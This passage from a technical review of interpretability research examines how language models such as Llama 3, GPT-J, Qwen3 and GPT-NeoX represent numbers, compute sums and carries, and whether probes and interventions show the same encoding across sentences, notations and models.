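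The reduced model answered "The sum of 36 and 59 is" as well as the full model, but it failed almost completely when the addition was part of a story or code. When the same numbers counted John's and Jane's cookies, it solved only 0.5% of the additions that the full model could solve. When they were variables in a line of Python, it solved 0.1%. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that understanding stories and code requires additional components. A model might, for instance, store information about 36 at the word "cookies", where the averaging would erase it. Their experiment doesn't show which of the missing connections matters.

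In GPT-J, the last token needed to attend to the others in eight layers, from 9 to 16, and even then the reduced model solved only 65% of the additions that the full model solves. These layers overlap with those where Stolfo and colleagues found large attention effects. The brief transfer in Llama 3 is therefore not typical of all models.

### Digits at the last token

Yan also examined how Llama 3 8B represents the digits of a sum once the last token no longer takes information from other tokens. The direction for a tens digit of 5 is the average state for sums with that digit minus the average for other sums. To change the model's answer from 423 to 453, Yan subtracted the direction for a tens digit of 2 and added the one for 5. This worked when the directions came from sums with the same hundreds digit as the answer, but largely failed otherwise.

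Llama 3 does not keep the digit places completely separate, since its direction for a tens digit of 5 differs between 453 and 853. But Yan found that a rotation maps the whole set of tens directions for one hundreds digit closely onto the set for another. The rotated directions worked almost as well as directions learned for the correct hundreds digit. This adds little to the geometric result, because Yan fitted the rotation to those same learned directions, so the rotated ones are nearly identical to them.

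### What the model would answer at each layer

In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) applied the logit lens after every attention and MLP module of the 44-layer GPT-NeoX-20B to see when the answer emerges. Their prompts had the form "Please calculate 306 + 136 =".

Around layer 9, the probability of number tokens rose sharply, perhaps because the model had identified that the answer would be a number, but these numbers were unrelated to the correct answer. Around layer 28, the top predictions after attention came closer to the right size. The correct answer became more likely only around layers 35 to 40, and its probability rose steeply again in layer 44. With numbers up to 99, the correct answer appeared as early as layer 26 and became the top prediction between layers 32 and 34.

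Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model may solve easy sums by a different mechanism from harder ones. Alternatively, it could use the same mechanism for all sums but need more layers to separate the right answer from its neighbours when there are more candidates.

Attention at the last token made the first operand the logit lens's top prediction in at least one layer for 49% of the sums, and the second operand for 45%. Usually only one of the two appeared. Baeumel and colleagues infer that the model may use one operand as an argument and gradually transform the other into the result. But the logit lens would not detect an operand stored outside the readout directions.

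In the same paper, the logit lens showed the plus sign clearly only at layer 37, where it was the predicted token after attention in 97.6% of the sums. Yet replacing the attention output at layer 14 with the output from a subtraction lowered the probability of the correct sum by more than 30%. Information about the operator must therefore have reached the last token more than twenty layers before the logit lens showed it clearly.

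### The carry problem

People add long numbers from right to left because each column can pass a carry to the next, but language models write from left to right. Changing 347 + 652 to 347 + 653 changes the sum from 999 to 1000, and its first digit from 9 to 1, because 7 + 3 produces a carry that passes through the tens and the hundreds. A model that writes one digit per token has to compute this whole chain of carries before it writes the first digit.

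If the digits in column i add up to tᵢ and the carry into that column is cᵢ, then

digit i = (tᵢ + cᵢ) mod 10

cᵢ₊₁ = ⌊(tᵢ + cᵢ) / 10⌋

with c₀ = 0 for the units. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that models avoid following the chain and look only one column ahead. With two operands, this is usually enough. If the tens add up to 8 or less, there is no carry into the hundreds, and if they add up to 10 or more, there is always one. Only when they add up to 9 does the answer depend on the units.

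Baeumel and colleagues trained probes at the position where the model is about to write the first digit. In Mistral-7B and Gemma 7B, which write digits separately, the probes identified the last digit of the sum in less than 24% of cases at every layer. They could read the tens digit considerably more easily. In Llama 3 8B, which has to write all three digits at once, the probes could read every digit.

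Mistral and Gemma also made their mistakes where the hypothesis predicts them. They often got the first digit of the answer wrong when the tens digits added up to 9, as in 246 + 155 and 256 + 142, but did well on other sums, with or without carries.

The overall accuracy fits less well than the paper suggests. Baeumel and colleagues assume that the model guesses whenever the tens add up to 9, and predict

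(18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 19 = 97.4%

because two digits can have 19 different sums. This was close to the measured accuracy for the first digit, which was 97.1 to 98.0% for Gemma and 94.6 to 97.5% for Mistral. However, the 19 sums aren't equally likely. Ten of the hundred possible pairs of digits add up to 9, so a model that guesses in those cases should be right only about 95% of the time. Gemma did better, which suggests that it gets at least some information from the units.

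### A continuous carry in Qwen3-4B

A model could also take the lower columns into account imprecisely, instead of ignoring all but one. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that models estimate a continuous quantity and round it down to get the carry. They call it the carry potential:

Φ = t₁/10 + t₂/100 + t₃/1000 + …

Here t₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, t₂ the sum two columns to the right, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. For the hundreds, Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, and adding the carry gives 6, the first digit of 651.

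Wen and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model that writes one digit per token. They had it add three ten-digit numbers in each of 10,000 problems and recorded the residual stream just before each digit of the answer. They stopped at the first mistake in each problem, so an earlier wrong digit could not have caused the error they examined.

Up to layer 23, the probes predicted the next digit barely better than chance. At layer 24, they could read the column's own digit sum (modulo 10), the correct digit and the digit the model was going to write, and the error in reading Φ dropped. Information about the carry fluctuated more in the middle layers before it settled. The logit lens showed almost nothing until layer 30, when its accuracy began to rise. For about six layers, a linear probe can therefore read the digit, but the digit is not yet stored along the readout directions.

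Most of the geometry that Wen and colleagues describe comes from the final layer, just before the model writes the fifth digit. They used UMAP, a method that projects high-dimensional data into fewer dimensions while trying to keep neighbouring points together. The states formed ten clusters, one for each possible value of that digit. This is unsurprising so close to the output, but each cluster also contained separate strands for carries of 0, 1 and 2.

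Strands with the same column sum connected neighbouring clusters. If the digits in a column add to 1, for example, the correct digit is 1 with no carry, 2 with a carry of 1, and 3 with a carry of 2. The states for these cases lay along a path from cluster 1 through cluster 2 to cluster 3, and their order followed Φ. Wrong answers lay mostly in the gaps between clusters. A map like this can create misleading shapes, so Wen and colleagues also measured distances in the full 2,560-dimensional space and found a similar order.

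They explain the errors by assuming that the model's estimate of Φ contains random noise with standard deviation σ. The model gets the carry wrong when the noise pushes the estimate across a whole number. If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, then

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. Fitting this to the errors gave σ ≈ 0.05. The formula then predicts an error rate of 50% at Φ = 1.00, 34% at 1.02, 2% at 1.10 and practically zero at 1.50. The measured rates followed this pattern fairly closely (R² = 0.80), with peaks near whole numbers and low values in between. Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B showed the same pattern. For Qwen3-4B, the fitted noise grew to 0.12 with four operands and 0.25 with five.

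The carry potential also explains why 347 + 653 is difficult. For the hundreds, Φ is 1.00, compared with 0.99 for 347 + 652 and 0.92 for 341 + 651. A model that uses only the next column can't determine the carry in any of these sums, because the tens add up to 9 in all three. With σ = 0.05, the carry potential would give error rates of 50%, 42% and 5%. These figures are only illustrative, because σ comes from longer sums in a different model, but sorting such sums by their units would be a good way to test between the two hypotheses.

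Of the wrong digits at the fifth position, 93% were off by exactly one, as would happen with an incorrect carry. Such an error changes the whole answer by a power of ten, so incorrect carries may also explain many of the errors of 10 or 100 that Levy and Geva observed.

Wen and colleagues tried to correct the errors by reading the column sum and Φ with separate probes. When the model's digit was inconsistent with both, they calculated the digit from those two readings instead, which raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. In a variant of the method, supplying the true carry raised the share to 96.0%, while supplying the true column sum raised it to only 90.5%. The model's estimate of the carry is evidently less reliable than its addition within a column.

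The correction is weaker evidence for the geometry. A single probe trained directly on the correct digit did almost as well (89.1%), and in Qwen3-8B it did better. Wen and colleagues also changed digits by moving the final state from one cluster towards the next, and states near a boundary switched after a smaller push. But this close to the output, moving the state towards the cluster for 5 should favour the answer 5 whether or not the model represents a carry potential. The error pattern is the best evidence for the proposal. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't located the circuit that calculates the carry.

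### Explicit carries in small transformers

Multiplication makes the carry problem harder, since a column can contain several products and pass on a carry much larger than 1. For 36 × 59, the steps are:

| Column | Products | Carry in | Running sum | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 6 × 9 = 54 | 0 | 54 | 4 | 5 |
| Tens | 3 × 9 + 6 × 5 = 57 | 5 | 62 | 2 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 3 × 5 = 15 | 6 | 21 | 1 | 2 |

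The last carry becomes the thousands digit, so the result is 2,124. A model only needs to store each column's running sum, because that sum determines both the digit and the carry.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small two-layer transformers to multiply four-digit numbers. The models wrote the units digit first, so each carry went to the digit written next. With ordinary training, a two-layer model got less than 1% of the answers right, and a 12-layer model did no better. Both learned the outer digits of the answer but not the middle ones, which depend on the most products of digit pairs.

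The same small model reached 100% when its training examples initially included the intermediate steps, which the researchers then gradually removed. A linear probe could read the running sum much more accurately from this model than from the one that had failed.

The successful model prepares the products at earlier positions. In the first layer, each attention head typically looks at one digit from each operand, and the position keeps the outcome. When the model has to write a digit, the second layer collects what it needs from these positions. Bai and colleagues describe this as storing partial products, but an attention head that looks at digits a and b outputs roughly

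αA + (1 − α)B

where A and B are vectors for the two digits and α is the share of attention that goes to a. This identifies the pair but isn't yet the product, so an MLP still has to do the multiplying.

To test whether the model had failed because it lacked the running sum, Bai and colleagues also trained it so that a linear probe could read the sum from two attention heads. The two-layer model then reached 99% accuracy without seeing the intermediate steps.

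Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer transformers on the same task but with the highest digit first, so the model had to anticipate the carries. Putting a space between the digits raised accuracy from 1% to 78%, 80% and 89% in three runs. The space before each digit gives the model a position that doesn't have to represent a digit. But the researchers trained the version without spaces only once, and haven't established why the spaces help.

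At the space before a middle digit, the states formed a ring, and a state's angle on the ring corresponded to the incoming carry, from 0 to 30. By the last layer, they were grouped instead by the digit the model was about to write.

Satariyan and colleagues tested whether the model uses the ring by patching the state from a multiplication with a carry of 5 into one with a carry of 10. The two multiplications had the same column sum, so the difference in the digit came from the carry. For the thousands digit, patching the state at the space before it made the model answer as if the carry were 5 in 46% of cases after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. Because the column sums matched, the patched state might hold the running sum instead of the carry alone, and the running sum would be enough for the calculation.

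For the next digit to the left, the carry reached the space before that digit indirectly. Patching that space had no effect until after the fifth layer. In the two layers before that, patching had an effect at a neighbouring space, where the model was predicting another digit that depends on the same carry.

These small models show that a transformer can build an explicit carry or running sum, and even anticipate a long chain of carries. Pretrained models seem to handle carries less exactly, using either limited information from the lower columns or a noisy estimate. Satariyan and colleagues attribute the difference to training. Their models were trained on a million multiplications chosen to include many carries, whereas predicting ordinary text rarely requires getting carries right.

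### What a layer number means

The studies give similar accounts of the order of events, but the layer numbers differ:

| Model | Layers | Operands reach the last token | Result appears | Evidence for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 28 | 11–18 | 19–20 | Patching |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 15–16 | About 24 | Logit lens |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, larger numbers | 44 | 12–19 | 35–40 | Logit lens |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, numbers up to 99 | 44 | Not reported separately | From 26 | Logit lens |
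| Qwen3-4B | 36 | Not measured | 24 | Probe |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | Not measured | 30 | Logit lens |

Layer numbers are hard to compare across models. Layer 24 is three quarters of the way through Llama 3 8B but only a little more than halfway through GPT-NeoX-20B. Using percentages of depth doesn't solve this, because the operands arrive around halfway through Llama 3 and mostly earlier in GPT-NeoX. Even within one model, the layers identified depend on the size of the numbers and on the method. Tokenization also affects the comparison, since Llama 3 produces a complete three-digit answer as a single token and Qwen3 produces one digit at a time. Comparisons are safer within one model and with one method, such as comparing the layers at which the same sum becomes readable in different formats.

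A result that becomes readable at layer 24 may have been computed in an earlier layer. In the prompts for Qwen3-4B, the third operand comes after the first two, so the model could add up a column at the third operand's digits and only later copy the sum to the position that writes the answer. Wen and colleagues probed only that last position, where such a copy would look like a sudden calculation. They found that information about the carry increases most sharply in the outputs of attention modules, which is compatible with copying. Llama 3 can manage without calculations at earlier tokens, but nobody has shown the same for Qwen3.

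In Satariyan and colleagues' network, for example, anyone who patched only the space before the digit would have concluded that the carry first appeared after the fifth layer, although the model was already using it at a neighbouring position two layers earlier.

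## What it means for an encoding to be the same in two contexts

The number 36 can appear in an equation, in a story about cookies or in a picture. The claim that a model encodes 36 the same way in two of these contexts can mean at least five things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The number is readable in both contexts | Fit a separate probe in each context |
| One probe reads it in both | Fit a probe in one context and apply it unchanged in the other |
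| The contexts have shared directions | Learn a causal subspace in one context and swap coordinates along it in the other |
| The contexts have shared geometry | Check whether a rotation maps the numbers' positions in one context onto those in the other |
| The same neurons or heads do the work | Find the important ones in each context, then remove or transfer those that appear in both |

Across contexts, as in a single context, only tests that intervene on the model can establish that it uses the number. *Use and usability* (2026) makes the same distinction between usable and used information in several fields.

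### An example with two axes

Suppose the residual stream had only two coordinates, and the model stored the number n as

context A: (n, 0)

context B: (0, n)

Suppose a model encodes the number n as (n, 0) in context A and as (0, n) in context B. A separate probe fitted in each context recovers the number perfectly. The distance between any two numbers is also the same in both contexts (23 for 36 and 59, for example), so any measure that compares distances gives a perfect score. But the probe fitted in A uses only the first coordinate, which is always 0 in B, so when applied in B it gives the same output for 36, 59 and 95.

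An intervention along A's direction fails in B too. In A, replacing the first coordinate of a base state for 95 with that of a donor state for 64 turns (95, 0) into (64, 0). In B, the two states are (0, 95) and (0, 64), so the same replacement changes nothing because both first coordinates are 0.

A 90° rotation, which moves (x, y) to (−y, x), makes both the probe and the change from A work in B. It turns the probe's direction from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which reads B correctly. In A, the change from 95 to 64 is (−31, 0), which the rotation turns into (0, −31). Adding this to B's encoding of 95, (0, 95), gives its encoding of 64, (0, 64). The two contexts therefore have shared geometry, even though they encode numbers along different directions.

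Although A and B store n along different axes, the same neuron could respond to n identically in both. For example, a neuron with the pattern K = (1, 1) receives x · K = n in each context, so its response to 36 is the same. Conversely, if both contexts stored n as (n, 0), the model could still use one set of neurons to add numbers in equations and another to add them in stories.

### Probes and directions

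Something close to the two-axis example occurs in real models. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) examines how models represent whether an answer is correct, rather than how they represent numbers. A probe trained on one set of questions scored 0.18 to 0.47 on another set, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A new probe trained on the second set scored 0.99, and the two probes' directions were almost at right angles.

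But a probe can fail to transfer even when two contexts share a direction. Suppose context A stores n as (n, n) and context B stores it as (n, 0). The probe with the smallest weights that works in A averages the two coordinates, so it reads 36 as 18 in B. The equivalent probe from B uses only the first coordinate, so it works in both contexts. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found a similar asymmetry, though not necessarily for the same reason. Probes trained on ordinary sentences also worked on synthetic maths prompts, but probes trained on the maths prompts didn't work on sentences. Researchers should therefore test transfer in both directions.

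For interventions, the difficulty is that swaps may simply succeed less often in one context than in the other. Juan and colleagues correct for this with

recovery = (reused − random) / (own − random)

All three terms are success rates for swaps between inputs from context B. "Reused" is the rate along the subspace learned in A, "own" the rate along B's own subspace, and "random" the rate along random directions. If these rates were 40%, 70% and 10%, the recovery would be 50%. Juan and colleagues measured a recovery of roughly half between text and images for the same operation. It rose to 91% when they rotated and rescaled the changes first.

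### Comparing distances

Representational similarity analysis, a standard way of comparing geometry, lists the distances between all pairs of numbers in each context and correlates the two lists. As Juan and colleagues point out, it gives the same score whether two contexts use identical directions or rotated ones, so it can't establish shared directions. Procrustes analysis looks for the rotation itself. In the notation of Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, it finds the smallest possible value of

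M² = ‖sXR + 1tᵀ − Y‖²

The rows of X and Y are the vectors for the same numbers in two contexts, R is a rotation (or reflection), s a scale factor and t a shift. A value of M² means little by itself. Hu and colleagues compared their values, about 0.010 on average, with the 0.077 to 0.273 they got after shuffling which vector went with which number.

Restricting R to rotations makes the test meaningful. Hu and colleagues used the numbers from 1 to 9, and an unrestricted linear map can send nine linearly independent vectors exactly onto any nine targets, even if the two sets are arranged differently. A rotation with a single scale factor preserves relative distances, so it can align the two sets only if their relative distances already match. An unrestricted map has to be tested on numbers that weren't used to fit it.

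The geometry can also match for information that no longer affects the answer. When Cacioli moved states along the direction that separates numbers on either side of a digit boundary, the models' confidence in telling numbers apart changed by up to 0.62 at layers 5 and 8. At layers 16 to 27, where the jump at the boundary was clearest, it changed by only 0.01 to 0.06.

### Comparing neurons and heads

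Whether two contexts involve the same units is usually measured by Jaccard overlap, the number of units identified in both contexts divided by the number identified in at least one. How high the overlap should be depends on what counts as a unit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for the important parts of five models in six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. When they counted attention heads and whole MLPs as units, the average overlap between two tasks was 0.56. Removing another task's heads and MLPs damaged performance on a task almost as much as removing its own.

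Single neurons distinguished the tasks far better, but which ones were important varied from one example to the next. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons that were important in one example were important in at least half of the task's examples. The neurons identified also depended heavily on the ranking method, and two methods applied to the same task and model produced lists with an overlap of 0.16. An overlap of 0.15 between equations and word problems could therefore be high or low, depending on how much the neurons overlap between two samples of equations and between equations and an unrelated task.

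A stronger test is whether the units found in one context are enough to perform the task in the other. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) ran this test on several tasks and found that the result can depend on which context the units come from. The circuit for naming the category something belongs to also worked for matching capitals with countries, but not the other way round.

Units that pass this test may still carry out different procedures in the two contexts. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this about their own results in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. Finding different units in each context also doesn't show that the procedures differ, because the circuit a search recovers may not be the only one for a mechanism (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026).

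### When both contexts lead to the same token

Whether the answer 52 comes from a text or an image, Gemma 4 has to write a 5 first. The output layer uses the same readout directions every time, so the final states will resemble each other even if the model encoded the number differently earlier. Probes, distances and swaps can all detect this resemblance.

One remedy is to remove the readout directions before comparing. Once their mean is subtracted, the vectors for the ten digits add up to zero, so they span at most nine directions. Juan and colleagues could separate these from the rest of their subspace. The same control could remove far more from Llama 3, whose thousand number tokens could span up to 999 directions.

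Another check is to compare pairs such as 52 and 57. Gemma 4 writes the same first digit for both, so any difference between their representations at that point must reflect more than preparation for the current token. Researchers could also compare contexts with different outputs, such as an answer in digits and an answer in words.

### When only solved problems count

When Naganna and colleagues identified neurons in each format, they kept only problems the model answered correctly. Juan and colleagues kept only problems the model solved in both text and images. This filtering is reasonable for studying how a model succeeds, but it can make the contexts look more alike than they are.

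De Varda and colleagues identified the 1% of MLP neurons in each of 13 models that mattered most for addition and subtraction problems written in numerals. They then measured how much the same neurons contributed when the problems were written in words. In 12 of the models, the neurons contributed significantly more to the English problems that the model solved than to those it got wrong. Discarding the wrong answers would have left mainly the cases in which the model works with words as it does with numerals.

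Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 word problems the same way it solves equations, and fails the other 60 because it uses a different method. Studying only those 40 would suggest that the model always handles word problems and equations the same way. De Varda and colleagues avoided this bias by measuring which neurons were responsible for the model's own answer, right or wrong.

### When a probe learns from both contexts

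In the two-axis example, a probe trained on A and B together can learn the direction (1, 1). It reads every number perfectly in both contexts, even though A and B store the number along perpendicular directions. Good accuracy after pooled training therefore doesn't show that the contexts share a direction. The same caution applies to the probes that Naganna and colleagues trained on all four arithmetic operations at once.

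The solution is to test the probe on a context left out of its training. If a third context stored numbers along a third axis, the pooled probe would output 0 for every number in it. Success on a left-out context is therefore evidence that the contexts share something, and varied training data can make what they share easier to find. In *The Confidence Manifold*, training on three sets of questions instead of one raised Mistral-7B's scores on two sets outside the training data by 42 and 33 points.

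### When the model never computed the value

A linear probe can do addition itself, so a probe for the sum 95 could transfer between equations and stories merely because the last token holds copies of 36 and 59 in both. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) presents tests to distinguish a computed value from the numbers used to compute it. It mainly studies Ouro-1.4B, a small model that passes its state through the same layers up to four times.

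Copies were widespread and easy to miss. From 77 word problems, Merin made sets of ten prompts that differed only in the last digit of one number. Subtracting a set's average state from each prompt's state removes what the ten share, so the remaining differences must come from that digit. After this subtraction, a probe trained on other problems identified the digit from the state at the prompt's last token in 92 to 97% of cases. An ordinary probe, which uses one prompt at a time, was right in 15 to 23% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing. In a larger experiment with four models and up to 45,000 training questions, the best ordinary probe reached 52%.

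The ordinary probe fails because the digit changes the state very little compared with the differences between questions. So a failed probe in a second context is weak evidence that the number is missing there or has a different encoding. Irrelevant details also affect the state. When Merin added a sentence about benches in a park, the minimal-pair probe could read both the number of benches and their colour at the last token.

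To find out whether a state contains more than copies, Merin calculated a copy ceiling. If a state is just a vector for a plus a vector for b, a linear probe can only give a candidate answer a score of the form f(a) + g(b). Such a score can't even tell whether a + b is odd. It would have to be higher for 0 + 1 and 1 + 0 than for 0 + 0 and 1 + 1, but

[f(0) + g(1)] + [f(1) + g(0)] = [f(0) + g(0)] + [f(1) + g(1)]

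so the two pairs have the same total. Merin mostly used the remainder of a + b after division by 5, where copies are similarly insufficient. The copy ceiling is the accuracy that a probe reaches when its only input is the separate digits, and any accuracy above it means that the state combines them somehow.

The combination need not be the one the problem requires. When Ouro was about to answer questions like "What is A plus B?", the probe exceeded the copy ceiling by 37 percentage points for a + b and by 46 for a − b, although the problem required only the sum. The state apparently contained a general mixture of the operands, from which a probe can read many functions of them.

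Merin then turned to problems of the form a + b − c. Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13, and the model has to answer 47 without writing the intermediate 60. In a second version, someone takes stickers from her in the first step, so the intermediate is a − b. Just before the last digit of the answer, the probe exceeded the copy ceiling by these amounts:

| First step | a + b | a − b |
|---|---|---|
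| Someone gives her stickers | 21 points | 8 points |
| Someone takes her stickers | 8 points | 27 points |

The combination the problem needed was more readable than the other. This comparison later failed a check on a case where the model certainly computed the value. A revised version, based on shares of variance, passed its checks and gave the same result, but by a small margin. After Merin removed the copies and the answer's last digit, a + b explained 0.6% of the remaining variance in the "gives" problems and a − b explained 0.4%.

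This still doesn't show that Ouro computed 60. At that point the model has almost finished the answer, 47, and holds a copy of 13. Since 47 + 13 = 60, a mixture of the two is indistinguishable from the missing intermediate, a + b. Before the answer began, a + b was not readable above the copy ceiling.

Swapping the a + b component between two problems changed the digit as predicted in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions and 91% for the answer's own directions. Merin leaves open whether the model uses the intermediate sum a + b.

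In a clearer case, Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country in which a given city lies, without naming the country. From layer 12 on, the country could be read from the state at the prompt's last token in 92 to 100% of cases, but replacing that entire state had no effect on the answer up to layer 20. At the city's token, replacing only the directions for the country changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of pairs. Comparing contexts only at the last token could therefore show excellent agreement in a value that the model doesn't use there.

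## The same number in different sentences, notations and models

If a model stores 36 along the same directions in a recipe, a medical code and a sum, one probe should be able to read it in all three. Researchers have tested whether probes trained on one sentence or notation work on another, and whether probes trained on bare sums work on written reasoning. The probes work well in some of these cases and poorly in others.

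### One probe for many sentences

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test, in *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models*. A revised version, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, appeared at a conference in July 2026, and some of its claims differ from the original's.

Their sinusoidal probe gives each candidate number n a score:

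score(n) = (W_out s(n)) · (W_in h)

Here h is the residual stream vector and s(n) is a list of sines and cosines calculated from n. The probe learns the matrices W_in and W_out and predicts the candidate with the highest score. The sinusoidal probe can identify 36 even if the number never occurred in its training data, because it calculates s(36) from a formula, whereas an ordinary classifier has to learn a separate direction for 36 from examples of it. In the revised version, a second type of probe also learns the frequency, phase and strength of each wave.

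The contexts came from eight datasets of recipes, legal dates, medical codes and maths questions, with about 676,000 entries in total. Štefánik and colleagues replaced the original numbers with random ones so that a probe could not predict the number from the surrounding text, as it could with the year in a date. They fitted a separate probe for each layer of six models and tested it on 100 numbers held out of training. Accuracy was above 90% in most cases and below 70% in only three. Random guessing would score about 0.1%.

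Probes trained on these sentences also worked on bare sums, but not vice versa. Štefánik and colleagues suggest that varied contexts act as regularisation, keeping the probe from relying on features peculiar to one kind of prompt. They warn against drawing broad conclusions from synthetic prompts alone, which most experiments on addition use.

The contexts are less varied than the list of topics suggests. Three sets of maths and reasoning questions supply 84% of the entries, and the legal dates come from only 50 documents. If the datasets were sampled in proportion to their size, the probes were trained mostly on maths questions written in ordinary language.

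The probes read each number at its own token. The embedding of 36 is the same in every sentence and stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it, so we should expect some transfer between sentences. Štefánik and colleagues attribute the consistency mainly to the residual stream. They found that the output of attention largely breaks the sinusoidal pattern and that the MLP then restores much of it. But the surviving embedding can't fully explain the consistency, because in the Llama models a probe fitted to the embeddings transfers poorly to the layers above. The early layers must convert the number into a different form, which then stays much the same.

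### Other layers, longer numbers and other models

Within one model, the representation of a number changes little between the second layer and the second to last. A probe fitted to one layer of Llama 3.2 1B worked very well on nearby layers. When Štefánik and colleagues trained a probe on all layers but one and tested it on the remaining layer, it was 95 to 100% accurate at every intermediate layer of three models. The first and last layers were exceptions, and transfer was weakest in OLMo 2 1B.

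Numbers above 999 take several tokens in these models. To see whether the last token also represents the earlier ones, Štefánik and colleagues put numbers of two to six tokens into BBC news articles that the models could not have seen in training. The probe recovered the token just before the last one from the last token with 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens, and the fifth token back was almost unreadable. The last token may therefore represent all of a nine-digit number such as 123,456,789, but it does not represent all of an 18-digit number, at least in a form this probe can read.

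A probe for one model often can't be applied to another because their residual streams differ in size. Štefánik and colleagues instead compared the number embeddings of eight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families. They calculated the similarity of every pair of numbers within each model and correlated the results across models. The correlations were higher for numbers than for random tokens in every pair of models, though some Phi models matched the others less well. This supports shared geometry at the input, but it doesn't show whether the models use the same directions or still match in later layers.

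They also found that the 63 strongest frequencies in the embeddings were the same in all eight models. This is limited evidence that the models represent numbers the same way, because Fu and colleagues found the most prominent frequencies even in simple counts of how often each number occurs in text. Models trained on similar text could therefore share these frequencies without encoding numbers alike in other respects.

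### From the first version to the published one

The first version focused more on tracing errors. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probe found the correct result at some layer for 94% of the model's division errors, 57% of its subtraction errors and 26% of its multiplication errors. Štefánik and colleagues concluded that particular layers were overwriting correct results. Removing suspect layers one at a time reduced division errors by 27 to 64%. In multiplication, removing a layer helped in only one of three cases, raising accuracy from 90.4% to 92.9%.

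A probe that checks every layer has many chances to find the right number, so the 94% overstates how often the model had computed the answer. The revised version moves this analysis to an appendix and adds that the probe rarely reads the correct result in the lower layers, which limits how widely the method applies.

The published paper instead emphasises an intervention that strengthens the sinusoidal structure. Štefánik and colleagues used gradient descent to adjust embeddings to fit the probe better. According to the abstract, this can reduce the models' arithmetic errors. The experiment is better evidence than the probes alone that the structure affects answers, but it doesn't test whether the model uses the same structure for a number in a recipe and in a sum.

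The abstract also calls the representations "almost perfectly universal". The phrase fairly describes the middle layers of a single model when the probe is trained on varied sentences, but it is too strong for the comparison between model families, which covers only the embeddings. It also fits poorly with the failure of the probes trained on bare sums.

### Decimal and scientific notation

Changing the notation is a harder test than changing the sentence, because the number's own tokens differ. In Llama 3, 570 is a single token, while 5.7 × 10² takes several and ends in the exponent. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* used questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?", with one number in scientific notation and the other written normally. The numbers had two to nine digits. The paper trained linear probes at the last token of each numeral to predict log₂ of its value.

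With both notations in the training data, the best probe for Mistral-7B explained more than 99.8% of the variance, but the number of digits alone can explain about 99%. The median error of 2.3% is more impressive, since a probe that used only the number of digits would typically be off by more than 50%.

Because this probe learned from both notations, its success doesn't establish that they share a direction. A footnote in the paper reports the more informative test:

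| Probe trained on | Tested on | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Both notations | Both notations | over 99.8% |
| Decimal numerals | Scientific notation | 56% |
| Scientific notation | Decimal numerals | 34% |

The probes lose much of their accuracy when applied to the other notation. The paper's explanation is that many directions fit the training data equally well, but only some of them also fit the other notation. Part of the loss could also come from a shift or a change of scale along a shared direction, since a probe that doubles every number would also score badly. The simplest check would be to refit only the offset and scale for the second notation. If the probe still failed, the directions would have to differ.

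Accuracy was also much lower for numbers in real scientific papers, where the best probe for Mistral-7B explained only 51% of the variance, with a median error of 19%. The paper suggests that numbers in scientific text play many different roles, which the model may represent in different subspaces, so one linear probe can't cover them all. A temperature, a p-value and a version number might each have their own directions for size. The encoding would then depend on context, but the paper doesn't test this explanation. It proposes using several probes and choosing the best one for each number.

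There are also less interesting explanations. The probe was trained on 4,000 examples, slightly fewer than the 4,096 coordinates of Mistral-7B's residual stream, so it had little data from which to learn what the different uses have in common. The search pattern that collected the numerals would also have matched "Section 3.2", where 3.2 is a label rather than a quantity. And the share of variance explained depends on how widely the numbers are spread, so 51% and 99.8% aren't directly comparable. The median errors don't have that problem, and they still differ by a factor of eight.

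### Reading a comparison and answering with it

The same paper gave the models one worked example and asked them which number was larger. It then trained a linear classifier to predict the larger number from the last token of the question.

| Model | Model's answer | Classifier | Answer after fine-tuning | Answer after fine-tuning with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
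| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 99.0% |

A classifier could do the comparison itself by subtracting one encoded size from the other. If it did only that, it should do no better than comparing the two sizes that the earlier probes decoded. In four of the seven open models, the classifier did much better than that when the numbers were close, so these models probably compare the numbers internally.

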